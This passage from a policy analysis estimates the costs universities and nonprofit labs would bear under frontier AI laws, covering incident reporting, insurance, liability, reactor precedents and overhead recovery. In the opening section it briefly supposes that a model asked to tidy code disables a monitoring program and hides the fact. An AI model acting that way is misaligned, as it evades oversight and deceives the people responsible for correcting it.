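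Under this definition, a university whose model weights were stolen would have to report the theft in California only if somebody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt. SB 1047 went further and covered any theft, escape or serious failure of controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

None of these texts requires an injury for the fourth kind, which may be the most likely to occur in a research group. Some academics deliberately provoke deception to study it, and the laws exclude behaviour that appears in a test designed to elicit it. But if a student asked a model to tidy up some code and it disabled a monitoring program and hid the fact, the group would have to decide quickly whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk or was just a bug.

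A 72-hour reporting deadline includes weekends, so a group that discovered an incident at six on a Friday evening would have to report it by six on Monday evening, possibly during the winter closure when the professor was abroad. The university would need a named person and a deputy who can file the report, a one-page guide to what counts as a reportable incident, a lawyer available at weekends, and logs detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. Students and visitors would have to know whom to call, because a court might treat their knowledge of an incident as the university's.

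The form is simple. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the event involved internal use, and the developer can amend the report later. Many universities are used to similar deadlines. Defence contracts require them to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and European privacy law sets the same limit for many breaches of personal data. Adapting an existing procedure might take a week.

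A university that releases a model's weights openly avoids most of the monitoring burden, because it cannot see how people use their copies and the California text does not clearly require it to look. It would usually learn of an incident from a journalist or a message to the contact address.

### Official estimates of the paperwork

The US Commerce Department came closest to an official estimate of the compliance burden in September 2024, when it proposed that developers report to it every quarter. The rule would have applied to anyone planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations within six months, and to operators of very large clusters. Under the proposed definition, "company" could expressly include academic institutions and research centres (Federal Register, 2024).

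The department estimated a burden of 5,000 hours a year across all respondents and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours, or a sixth of one person's working year. That would cost about $37,000 at $110 an hour, roughly the rate for a $220,000 salary. The per-company figure is imprecise because with only five respondents, the same total would come to 1,000 hours, or $110,000, each.

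Those hours covered answering questions about training plans, ownership of the weights, security and safety test results, but evidently not running the tests. Respondents would have had 30 days to answer the department's first questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven for clarifications.

The trade association CCIA considered quarterly reports too burdensome. In its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), it asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to respond to follow-up questions. A university with a single project would have had to email the Commerce Department in each of the seven quarters after its last qualifying activity to confirm that it had nothing to report. The department had not yet finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

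State duties would cost a small developer about $20,000 in the first year, based on 40 hours for a transparency report, 40 to set up incident reporting and 100 a year for the contact address. The federal proposal's $37,000 is a reasonable upper estimate for the same developer.

European figures are less useful. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of complying with the AI Act at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The estimates were for products such as recruitment software. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models later, so the estimates do not cover those rules and cannot sensibly be scaled up to a model that cost millions to train.

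### What research-security paperwork has cost universities

Universities tend to expect any new federal form to be expensive, and they have some evidence. The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research institutions, asked its members what it cost to comply with rules requiring researchers to disclose their outside funding and affiliations. COGR's *Research Security and the Cost of Compliance* (2022) gives these averages for the first year:

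| Type of cost | Larger institutions (22 responses) | Smaller institutions (4 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| New staff | $140,160 | $47,083 |
| Time of existing staff | $91,243 | $33,250 |
| Information technology | $147,050 | $12,500 |
| Preparation, training and other costs | $65,555 | $7,369 |
| **Total** | **$444,008** | **$100,202** |

The larger institutions each spent at least $100 million a year in federal research money. COGR multiplied their average cost by 116, the number of universities in that group, to get a national cost of $51.5 million.

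The sample is small, the members volunteered, and some of the costs were projections. COGR also represents institutions that want less paperwork or more money to do it. Still, the results illustrate how fixed costs take up a larger share of a smaller budget. The smaller institutions' average cost would be 0.67% of federal research spending at a university that spends $15 million, while the larger institutions' average would be 0.04% at a university that spends $1 billion.

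The average for larger institutions is 12 times the Commerce Department's figure for one AI developer, mostly because disclosure rules affect more people. They apply to every senior researcher with a federal grant, which at a big university means thousands of people, new software and mandatory training. A frontier model involves perhaps 40 people. COGR's figures are therefore a poor guide to the cost of a transparency report, but they do show how expensive an AI rule could be if it made a whole campus keep records.

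A university may also have very few staff for routine research-security work. A speaker at a 2025 workshop said that one and a half full-time employees supported this work at Northeastern University, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025). Those employees could not easily take on a frontier AI framework as well.

COGR's wider argument is that compliance burdens accumulate. In a survey on the National Institutes of Health's data-sharing policy, COGR (2023) complained that for three decades new compliance requirements had in effect been unfunded federal mandates. A $20,000 duty is small on its own, but it usually goes to an office that is already short of staff.

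### How the Apertus team documented its model

Apertus, the large Swiss model, is an example of academics planning for compliance. Switzerland is outside the European Union, but the team wanted people in the EU to use the model, so it published two documents for the AI Act along with the weights: a public summary of the training data and a document following the European Commission's code of practice.

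The summary was probably easier to write for the Apertus team than for a company, which might have to negotiate every line with its lawyers. The Commission's template requires a provider to list its main data sources, describe how it collected web pages and explain how it dealt with copyright. The team had already decided to release its data-processing code and describe its sources in a scientific paper, so it had much of the material.

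The team spent more work making the statements true than writing them. It respected website owners' requests to keep AI crawlers away, and removed pages collected before the owners objected. It also filtered out some personal information and toxic material, and changed the training method to make the model less likely to repeat long passages word for word. Each step required engineers to write software, run it over trillions of tokens and check what it had removed.

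It is hard to say how much of this effort the act caused. A careful university might have removed personal data anyway, and memorisation is a normal subject of academic research. If two people each spent a month on the documents and an engineer spent three months on filters that the team would not otherwise have built, the work would cost about $92,000 at the salary used above, or less than 1% of the market price of the computing.

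Some obligations continue after release. The team set up one email address for privacy requests and another for copyright requests. It cannot remove a person's details from copies of the model that others have downloaded, so it planned to offer an output filter based on the deletion requests it received. It advised users to download the latest filter every six months. Someone has to answer the requests and update the filter for as long as people use the model, even if the grant that paid for training has run out.

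## Insurance and liability

No frontier AI law in force requires developers to buy insurance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois statutes, and insurance is not among them. The EU's AI Act doesn't require insurance either, nor did SB 1047. The FRONTIER Act's provisions on frameworks, audits and verification don't mention it. A university with a frontier model could therefore decide whether to insure it, though it would have trouble finding a policy that covered a catastrophe.

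### Proposals for compulsory insurance

Proposals to make insurance compulsory come mainly from scholars. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, notes that frontier developers create risks that mostly fall on other people. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he suggests that legislatures require liability insurance in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy the model if it had neither an affordable policy nor enough capital to insure itself.

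Weil's article *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* discusses requiring insurance for training as well as deployment. A training requirement would apply to a university before anyone knew what its model could do, and even if the university never released the model.

Weil's essay names no amount of insurance. The nearest thing to a price is in Reti and Weil's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which proposes catastrophe bonds for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them interest every year. If a defined catastrophe happened, the investors would lose some or all of the money, which would go towards compensation. Regulators could make a minimum bond a condition of a licence. The price would be

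annual payment = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss.

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the fund per year and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, which gives an annual payment of 10% to 14% of the fund. If five large companies each paid about $10 million a year, their $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million.

At those rates, a university that wanted $100 million of protection would pay $10 million to $14 million a year, or 7% to 10% of the $140 million computing bill in the earlier example. An academic model weaker than those already in public use should be less risky, and with an expected loss of 0.2%, the same formula gives $1 million to $1.4 million a year. But no loss records support either expected-loss figure, and the university would also have to pay lawyers and risk modellers to set up the bond.

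Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that companies have no reason to insure against harms they don't expect to be held liable for. Requiring them to buy insurance would not solve this, because the premiums would no longer track the risk.

### Liability and fines

Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. One of the main disputes over SB 1047 was how far this liability extends to injuries caused by strangers' use of published weights.

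Politicians are proposing both to expand and to limit AI developers' liability. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has drafted a separate CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). In Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill that would shield frontier developers from liability for mass-casualty events, on certain conditions. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the bill defines a frontier model as one using more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million in computing. A university whose model met either threshold might qualify for the shield.

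Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. It would make a frontier developer liable for a catastrophe even if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution, which goes further than negligence law. Catastrophes include 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year. Any frontier developer in the chain that produced the model could have to pay the whole award, and could then recover shares from the others. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. The bill does not require insurance.

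The bill appears to exempt accredited universities, but the exemption applies only to a body that is not the frontier developer of the harmful model. It would therefore protect a university that adapted a company's model, but not one that trained its own. A companion bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

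Fines, unlike damages, go to the state and not to victims. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 1047's maximum penalty as 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for any later one. For a project whose only such cost was $140 million of computing, the maximum would have been $14 million for the first violation and $42 million for each later one, so three violations could have cost $98 million.

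The June wording could have produced much larger fines, because "develop" might include exploratory work. If exploration took up 82% of the effort, as the Allen Institute for AI estimates for some projects, the fine would have been based on about $778 million, and the first fine could have been up to $78 million. The final bill limited the fine by counting only the market price of the computing that trained the model. Because it used the market price, a university with donated computing could have owed $14 million on a project that had never had that much cash.

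The June version also required courts to disregard a corporate structure that a developer had set up to unreasonably avoid liability, so a university could not safely have relied on putting the model in a subsidiary with no assets.

| Law or bill | Who could have to pay | Maximum fine | Effect on the $140 million project |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Any covered developer | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $14 million, then $42 million |
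| SB 53, California | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | 0.7% of the computing cost |
| RAISE Act, New York, and SB 315, Illinois | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.7%, then 2.1% |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Any frontier developer | $1 million per violation per day | $14 million for a report two weeks late |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher | At least a €15 million maximum |

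The three state laws create little penalty exposure to insure. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) contrasts SB 53's $1 million penalty limit with SB 1047's focus on liability for harm. The federal bill allows harsher penalties, but a court would be unlikely to impose the maximum on a research group that published a document late. Liability policies commonly exclude fines, so the main use of insurance would be to pay damages and legal costs.

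### How universities and nonprofits carry risk

Large universities already insure much of their own risk. They set aside money for expected claims and buy outside insurance for losses above a certain size. Some own a captive insurer, a company that insures its owner, such as the University of California's Fiat Lux. Smaller institutions can join a mutual such as United Educators, which its member schools and colleges own.

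Mutuals and captives work well for slips, car accidents and malpractice, because claims are frequent enough to predict and one campus's bad year rarely coincides with everyone else's. A frontier model would be a poor fit. If one member of a mutual had such a model and 1,000 did not, the others would share a risk they had not created, and they would probably vote to exclude it. A captive can give its owner access to reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), but the university still bears any loss the captive does not pass on to them.

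Public universities have another protection. State law often limits what people can recover from them, although the details vary a good deal:

- Texas limits claims against state bodies to $250,000 per person and $500,000 per incident for injury or death, and allows only certain kinds of claim.
- Illinois generally limits tort awards against the state and its universities to $2 million per claimant.
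- California has no general limit of this kind, but public bodies there do not pay punitive damages.

A private university is usually liable for the full claim. Massachusetts, however, limits a charity's liability for accidents in its charitable work to $20,000, which might help the Massachusetts Institute of Technology if a victim sued under that state's law. Such limits protect a university's budget by leaving victims without compensation. They also undermine compulsory insurance for the reason Weil and Arnold give, since a premium based on a $500,000 maximum would barely reflect how dangerous the model was.

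A small nonprofit lab has the opposite problem. It may be fully liable but have very little to lose. Roughly,

expected cost to the developer = probability of the harm × the smaller of the harm and the developer's assets.

In one of Weil's examples, deploying a system carries a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $2 billion. A nonprofit with $5 million in assets would expect to pay only $10,000 of that, and a university with $2 billion that creditors could reach would expect to pay only $4 million.

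Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In the same example, 100 people who each suffer $100,000 of harm would each receive another $20 million, which makes the developer pay for the $2 billion risk. Weil acknowledges that courts would have to relax the usual requirement of malice or recklessness. The method would also do little to deter the nonprofit with $5 million, which would go bankrupt long before it had paid, or the University of California, which pays no punitive damages. A duty to carry insurance therefore has the clearest purpose for small nonprofits, which are also the developers least able to afford it.

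Directors' and officers' insurance protects trustees and managers against claims over how they ran the organisation, but it usually excludes injuries to the public. It may still affect whether an organisation trains a model, because unpaid trustees are unlikely to approve a project that their own policy excludes.

### What insurers will sell

For years most liability policies did not mention AI, and it was often unclear whether they covered harm it caused. The law firm Fenwick explains that insurers are now adding explicit terms, which more often exclude such harm than cover it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies.

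The exclusion is optional, but it could spread quickly. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites an estimate that the office's forms underpin about 82% of American property and casualty policies. It also reports that the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced absolute AI exclusions for directors' and officers' policies, among others. Berkley's proposed language covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, but told them it had no immediate plans to do so.

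State regulators have approved a number of such requests, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most, according to PYMNTS. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy changes to help the United States develop a robust market for AI insurance.

These exclusions have no compute threshold. A nonprofit that fine-tunes a small open-weight model for a medical charity has no duties under any frontier law, yet it could lose insurance it had last year. For most academic groups, losing coverage is a more immediate problem than any obligation in SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

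Other insurers are moving towards covering AI risk. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), lists it among several start-ups that help insurers price AI risk and provide dedicated policies. Demand seems strong. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry research body, surveyed 600 people who help buy insurance for businesses. More than 90% saw a need for insurance against generative AI risks, and two-thirds would pay higher premiums for it. But those buyers mostly use AI in their businesses, and covering a faulty chatbot is very different from covering a model that helps someone make a weapon.

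Reti and Weil wrote in January 2026 that insurance against AI catastrophes was not available, for two reasons. Insurers set prices using stable records of past losses, which do not exist for frontier AI, and one catastrophe could exceed any single insurer's capital and strain the reinsurance industry. AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The proposed bond fund of $350 million to $500 million would cover at most 0.5% of that.

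### The precedent of university reactors

American law already has rules for universities that operate one potentially catastrophic technology, nuclear reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses about 30 research and test reactors, most of them at universities. Section 104(c) of the Atomic Energy Act requires the commission to impose "only such minimum amount of regulation" on research reactors as it needs to protect the public and national security. The stated aim is to permit widespread and diverse research. Universities must still hold a licence, employ trained operators and undergo regular inspections.

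The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the owners of nuclear power reactors to buy insurance, makes the whole industry contribute after a serious accident, and limits total liability. Congress soon added a special rule for nonprofit educational institutions. In 2024, it extended the act for another 40 years.

| Type of reactor | Private insurance required | Who pays above that |
|---|---|---|
| Large power reactor | $500 million per site | Owners of all such reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a surcharge, for a total of about $16 billion |
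| Reactor at a nonprofit educational institution, for educational activities | None | The institution pays the first $250,000, and the federal government up to $500 million |
| Other research reactors up to 10 megawatts | $1 million to $2.5 million, depending on power | The federal government, up to $500 million |

Once the commission finds that an institution qualifies for the educational exemption, it must waive the insurance requirement and sign the agreement to pay. If a public university cannot be sued because it is a state agency, under the act the federal government pays victims as though the university could be sued.

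A similar rule for AI would solve several of the problems above. A university would risk a known and affordable amount, victims would have a source of compensation to claim from, and the public would be no less protected from the work of a student at a public campus than at a private one. The rule would not cover nonprofit labs outside education, and neither does New York's university exemption. The rule would also be a large subsidy. At Reti and Weil's rates, $500 million of protection is worth $50 million to $70 million a year, or $5 million to $7 million if the academic model has a tenth of the risk.

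The analogy is weaker in physical terms. Research reactors are small, which limits how much radioactive material an accident could release. MIT's has a thermal power of 6 megawatts, about 1/500 of a large power reactor's. Training compute sets no comparable limit on what a model could do. A reactor also stays in one place, so an accident mostly harms people nearby, and $500 million would cover much of their compensation. Someone can copy a published model to thousands of machines in an afternoon, and the harm can occur in any country.

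The government also supervises reactors differently from AI models. It knows where every licensed reactor is, owns the fuel in most university reactors, and can order a shutdown, whereas none of the enacted frontier AI laws requires a licence. Removing a reactor's fuel reduces its risk, but ending an AI project doesn't reduce the risk from weights that are already public. A closed academic model on one guarded machine is much more like a reactor, as long as nobody steals the weights.

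Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI for a different reason. Regulators know how to make reactors safe, so the public can take on the largest risks, but no set of rules would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. In Weil's view, limiting liability makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. The university rule supports this argument. An institution with only $250,000 at stake has little financial reason to prevent a $500 million accident, so prevention depends on the licence and the inspections. A scheme for AI that copied the indemnity without these would leave out the more useful part.

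### Pricing risk or excluding poorer developers

Compulsory insurance could be fairer to academics than a compute threshold. An insurer could charge very little for a weak model trained with 10^26 operations and a great deal for a dangerous one trained with fewer. Premiums would make the developer pay for risk before anyone was hurt, and insurers could offer discounts for good security. Tech Policy Press credits nervous cyber insurers in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

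Weil's reply to universities that say their research benefits everyone is that governments should pay for those benefits directly, through grants and prizes, and still make developers bear the risks they create. A research funder could, for example, pay a university's insurance premium and let it keep part of any saving from a lower premium, which would give the university a reason to choose a safer design.

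This assumes that the premium depends on the model. In Reti and Weil's formula, expected loss accounts for only 2 percentage points of a 10% to 14% payment. The other 80% to 86% of the payment is what investors would charge for a novel and poorly understood risk. Even a careful university would pay most of that charge, because its care does not give investors a loss history. The cost of examining the model before setting a price is also largely fixed.

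The option to self-insure makes this more unequal. Weil would let developers deploy without a policy if their investors supplied enough capital. A large technology company could draw that capital from its reserves, but a nonprofit has no shareholders to provide it. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit, started with about $30 million, which a $10 million annual premium would have used up in three years. A richer lab could therefore be allowed to deploy its model when a poorer lab with an equally safe model was not.

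Reti and Weil argue that investors' refusal to buy the bonds at plausible prices would be a sign of danger. It would be informative if the investors had accepted the developer's rivals. But when insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies regardless of the model, a refusal is weak evidence that a particular university's work is dangerous. Open-weight models would probably be the hardest to insure, because the developer does not control the copies.

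A duty to insure against catastrophes would come close to banning nonprofits from building frontier models today, while the richest companies could continue. A smaller requirement, perhaps $10 million to $25 million for ordinary accidents, would be easier to meet if the new specialist insurers were willing to sell the coverage. The federal government could cover a limited amount of losses above that for universities and nonprofit labs that agreed to security checks and testing before release. Premiums would still partly reflect risk, and permission to do the research would not depend on wealth, but taxpayers would take on a risk that private insurers have so far declined.

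## The total for one project, and who would pay it

Compliance could cost a university consortium that trained a frontier model about $1.2 million to $20 million, or 1% to 14% of its spending on computing. A nonprofit lab that trained a model with a tenth as many operations would pay nearly as much, about $1.1 million to $14 million, on a computing budget of $14 million. Under the American laws in force, a developer in the lighter tier would have to spend very little of this. Its only clear duty is reporting, which would cost about $40,000 over three years.

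### Two imagined projects

The consortium trains one model with 10^26 operations. It has a team of 40 and spends $140 million renting 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each. The nonprofit lab has a team of 20 and trains a model with 10^25 operations on 1,000 chips. No American law now covers the lab, so we assume a legislature has lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations and, as SB 1047 would have done, given every developer above the threshold the same duties.

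Each project could choose one of three compliance programmes:

- **Low:** security at RAND's level SL2 for 18 months, basic tests for dangerous capabilities and the state reports. The team then publishes the weights.
- **Middle:** the same security and tests, but the weights stay private for three years. The project also writes a frontier AI framework and pays for two audits at the bottom of the price range.
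- **High:** security at SL3 for three years, more thorough tests that include a human trial, and two audits at the top of the range.

| Cost in millions of dollars | Consortium, low | Consortium, middle | Consortium, high | Nonprofit, low | Nonprofit, middle | Nonprofit, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.03 | 1.94 | 17.35 | 0.97 | 1.88 | 12.11 |
| Capability tests | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
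| Framework | – | 0.11 | 0.11 | – | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Reporting | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Audits, with staff time | – | 0.75 | 1.35 | – | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| **Total** | **1.18** | **2.96** | **19.57** | **1.12** | **2.90** | **14.33** |
| Share of computing cost | 0.8% | 2.1% | 14% | 8% | 21% | 102% |

These totals depend on the staffing levels, salaries and prices assumed earlier for each duty. The middle programme spends twice as much as the low one on security staff, tools and outside tests because it lasts twice as long. The totals exclude insurance, which none of the laws requires.

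The shares would be smaller if the budgets included the research team's salaries, at the $220,000 per person assumed for security staff. Salaries would add about $26 million to the consortium's budget over three years and $13 million to the nonprofit's. The middle programme would then cost 1.8% of the consortium's budget and 11% of the nonprofit's.

An independent estimate gives a similar figure for everything except security. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced the testing, outside evaluation and paperwork required by a strict draft of the EU's AI Act. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, its figures add up to about €980,000, compared with $1.02 million for the same kinds of work in the nonprofit's middle programme. The Future Society, which was campaigning for stricter rules, called the cost negligible at 0.42% of the investment, but it assumed that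 the developer would buy its own chips and invest €234 million. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros. The same compliance work would come to 7% or 8% of the nonprofit's $14 million.

Reporting could cost much more than the table assumes. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* cites an estimate by Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, that the Commerce Department's proposed quarterly reports would cost each developer $570,000 to $815,500 a year. If state reporting cost that much, the cost of the consortium's middle programme would rise to about $5 million. Wan does not run an AI developer, so this is weak evidence, but official estimates are not very reliable either. The same article describes a 2018 review by federal auditors, who found one paperwork estimate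 too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

### Why fixed costs matter

A $3 million compliance programme is about 2% of the consortium's computing budget and 21% of the nonprofit's. Almost nothing in the low and middle programmes depends on the size of the training run. Whether training takes 10^25 operations or 10^26, someone has to answer the contact address and an auditor has to read the same kinds of document.

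Some testing costs grow with training compute, but slowly. The Future Society assumed that internal evaluations take a third longer for every tenfold increase in compute. Its estimate of the total compliance cost rises only 1.7-fold between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, a hundredfold increase in compute.

The main costs that grow in proportion to the model are in the high programme, where monitoring slows the chips down and alarms stop them. Together these take about 4% of the computing budget. For a budget of C million dollars, the high programme's share is roughly

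share = 13.9 ÷ C + 4%.

A company that spent $1 billion on a training run would therefore pay about 5% for the programme that costs the nonprofit more than its whole computing budget. (The company would probably need better security than SL3, so its actual share might be higher.)

Fixed costs also give a small developer a strong reason to stay just below a threshold. If the nonprofit had only $14 million for computing and compliance, the middle programme would leave it $11.1 million for training. That would buy about 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, so it would no longer need the programme. The lab would do better to stop at 9.9 × 10^24 operations and spend nothing on compliance. A legislature that wanted to discourage larger models might welcome that result, but the public would get no safety report on a model almost large enough to require one.

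This problem comes mainly from giving every developer the same duties rather than from the lower threshold. If the new law kept California's two tiers, with the heavier duties starting at $500 million in revenue, the nonprofit would only have to file its reports, which would cost about 0.3% of its computing budget.

### What a university already has

Universities already do some of the work for other reasons. Those that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must run research security programmes, according to BakerHostetler's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline*. They must also certify that they will have a cybersecurity programme (EDUCAUSE Review, *Cautious Optimism on OSTP Research Cybersecurity Requirements*). Large campuses usually have export-control staff and lawyers who deal with data breaches.

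The overlap that would save the most money is in security monitoring. The five staff who provide continuous cover in the high programme cost $3.3 million over three years. If the campus already had a round-the-clock security centre that could take on the project, the consortium's total would fall from $19.6 million to about $16.3 million. A small nonprofit lab probably has no such centre and would have to hire the staff or a contractor.

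Existing programmes help less with duties specific to AI. Research security staff know how to check a visitor's foreign affiliations, but they are unlikely to know whether a model deceiving its developer counts as a critical safety incident. They also have little time to spare, since each funding agency sets its own certification deadline.

### How universities recover overhead

A federal grant reimburses a university's direct costs, such as the salary of a researcher who works on the project. It also contributes to indirect costs, or overhead, such as buildings, electricity, accounting and other services that many projects share. Attain Partners' *Indirect Cost Rates and Recovery* (2026), a study commissioned by two university associations, puts overhead at 25% to 30% of an average project's total budget.

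Each university negotiates a rate with the government, based on the university's audited costs. The government applies this rate to a base that includes salaries, supplies, services and travel, but excludes equipment and most of the money the university passes on to partners. The rate has a facilities part and an administrative part. Since 1991 the government has capped the administrative part at 26% of the base for universities, but not for companies or other nonprofits.

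Compliance mostly counts as administration, as explained in *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures* (2025), a paper from the NEA, a teachers' union. Most universities' administrative costs already exceed the cap. Administrative costs averaged 35.42% of the base in a 2023 survey of research universities, according to COGR's *Appendix 3 to F&A Survey Capstone* (2025).

Suppose a university has a base of $200 million and average costs. It spends $70.8 million on administration and can recover at most $52 million. If it spends another $1 million on AI compliance staff, its costs rise to $71.8 million but its recovery stays at $52 million, so it pays the extra $1 million from tuition, gifts or endowment income.

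The facilities part has no such cap, so a university could recover some of the cost of a guarded server room. But it has to pay for the room first and then claim the cost back through depreciation over years. It can claim only for the share of the room's use that supports federal research.

Frontier training projects also fit this system poorly. Donated computing generates no overhead because the grant pays nothing for it. If a grant paid for $140 million of rented computing, and the university could count all of it as services, the 26% administrative part alone would come to $36 million. The agency would surely object and might pay the cloud company itself. In a consortium, the lead university can count only the first $50,000 it passes to each partner, which brings in at most $13,000 per partner for administration.

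Attain Partners reports that universities failed to recover $6.8 billion of indirect costs in fiscal 2023, not counting administrative costs above the cap. That figure comes from the universities' own reports, and university associations naturally emphasise how much universities lose. The argument about an extra compliance officer requires only that the university already be over the cap, whatever the total. Attain Partners finds that more than 95% of universities that go through the full rate negotiation are over it.

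### The dispute over rates in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has tried to reduce overhead payments much further. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that it would cap the combined rate for facilities and administration at 15%. The National Science Foundation and the Energy and Defense departments soon announced the same limit. Courts blocked all four policies, so negotiated rates did not change that year, according to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026).

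On 5 January 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against NIH. Venable's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026) explains that the court did so because annual spending laws since 2018 had prohibited the cap and because the cap was inconsistent with the government's grant regulations. The administration did not take the case to the Supreme Court and dropped its appeals in the other three cases. But its fiscal 2027 budget request includes the 15% limit again.

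The dispute has since moved to the grant rules. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a broad revision that would not change how overhead rates are negotiated. But it would require agencies to prefer applicants with lower overhead rates when all else was equal, according to COGR, AAU and APLU's *OMB Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance* (2026). Agencies could also end grants that no longer matched their priorities, even if the researchers had done everything they promised.

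Congress has made the White House wait until mid-December to finish the rule. *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation and the Education Department have proposed similar rules in the meantime. The Senate's spending bills would keep the overhead rates that universities had negotiated in fiscal 2024 but would not block the rule, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Congress has not agreed on final bills, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

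For an AI project, the power to cancel grants may matter more than the rate. A university that lost its grant ten months into a training run would still have to guard the checkpoints and possibly pay for an audit. The preference for low rates would have a smaller effect, but on more projects. If a new secure building raised the university's facilities rate, it would slightly weaken every department's grant applications, including those unrelated to AI.

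### Restricted grants and sales

The 26% cap applies to universities but not to nonprofit labs, so a lab with a federal grant and a negotiated rate could recover a share of its compliance staff's cost. Many labs rely instead on foundations and individual donors, who often restrict their gifts to a particular project and allow only a small percentage for overhead. At 10%, a $14 million grant would provide $1.4 million for rent, accounting, management and all other overhead, but the middle compliance programme alone costs twice that.

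Timing makes this worse, because some of the duties continue indefinitely after a restricted grant ends on its set date. Those duties need unrestricted money, which small nonprofits tend to have least of.

A company can add the cost of compliance to its prices. If its annual revenue is at the states' $500 million threshold, a $3 million programme spread over three years costs 0.2% of sales each year. It also reuses its security team and framework for its next model. Companies that do research for the government have no cap on administrative costs and can earn a profit, according to Attain Partners.

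### Ways to lower the bill

The simplest remedy is to write compliance into the grant as a direct cost. A security engineer who works only on one model is a cost of that project, so the university could charge the salary to the grant without running into the cap. The funder would have to increase the award, though, or the nonprofit would lose a fifth of its computing to the middle programme. Experience with NIH's data-sharing policy is not very encouraging, since COGR found that NIH had created ways to share the cost but that it was uncertain how they would work in practice. This remedy takes little time, but the funder gains a say in the security plan and can stop paying while the duties continue.

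Sharing a secure facility would save the most on the high programme. Its security staff, engineering work and anti-copying software cost $9.9 million. If five projects split that equally, each would pay about $2 million, and the nonprofit's total would fall from $14.3 million to $6.4 million. Some evidence suggests that larger institutions spend proportionately less on administration. In COGR's survey, administration cost 39.6% of the base at universities with up to $100 million a year in research spending, but 32.1% at those with more than $400 million.

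Five projects would be hard to find, because no university or nonprofit has yet trained a model at this scale, and a facility built for a single project would save nothing. Managers of a shared facility could fill it with defence and medical research that needs similar protection, or a state could attach it to a public cluster such as Empire AI. Research groups would then have to wait for space and follow the host's rules on software and visitors. A serious break-in could also expose several groups' models at once.

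A public body could take over the audits. If the state paid the auditor's fees, the cost of the nonprofit's middle programme would fall by $600,000, to about 16% of its computing budget. A levy on large companies could fund this, and New York already charges large frontier developers for its regulator's running costs. Public payment might also produce better audits, because evaluators now depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

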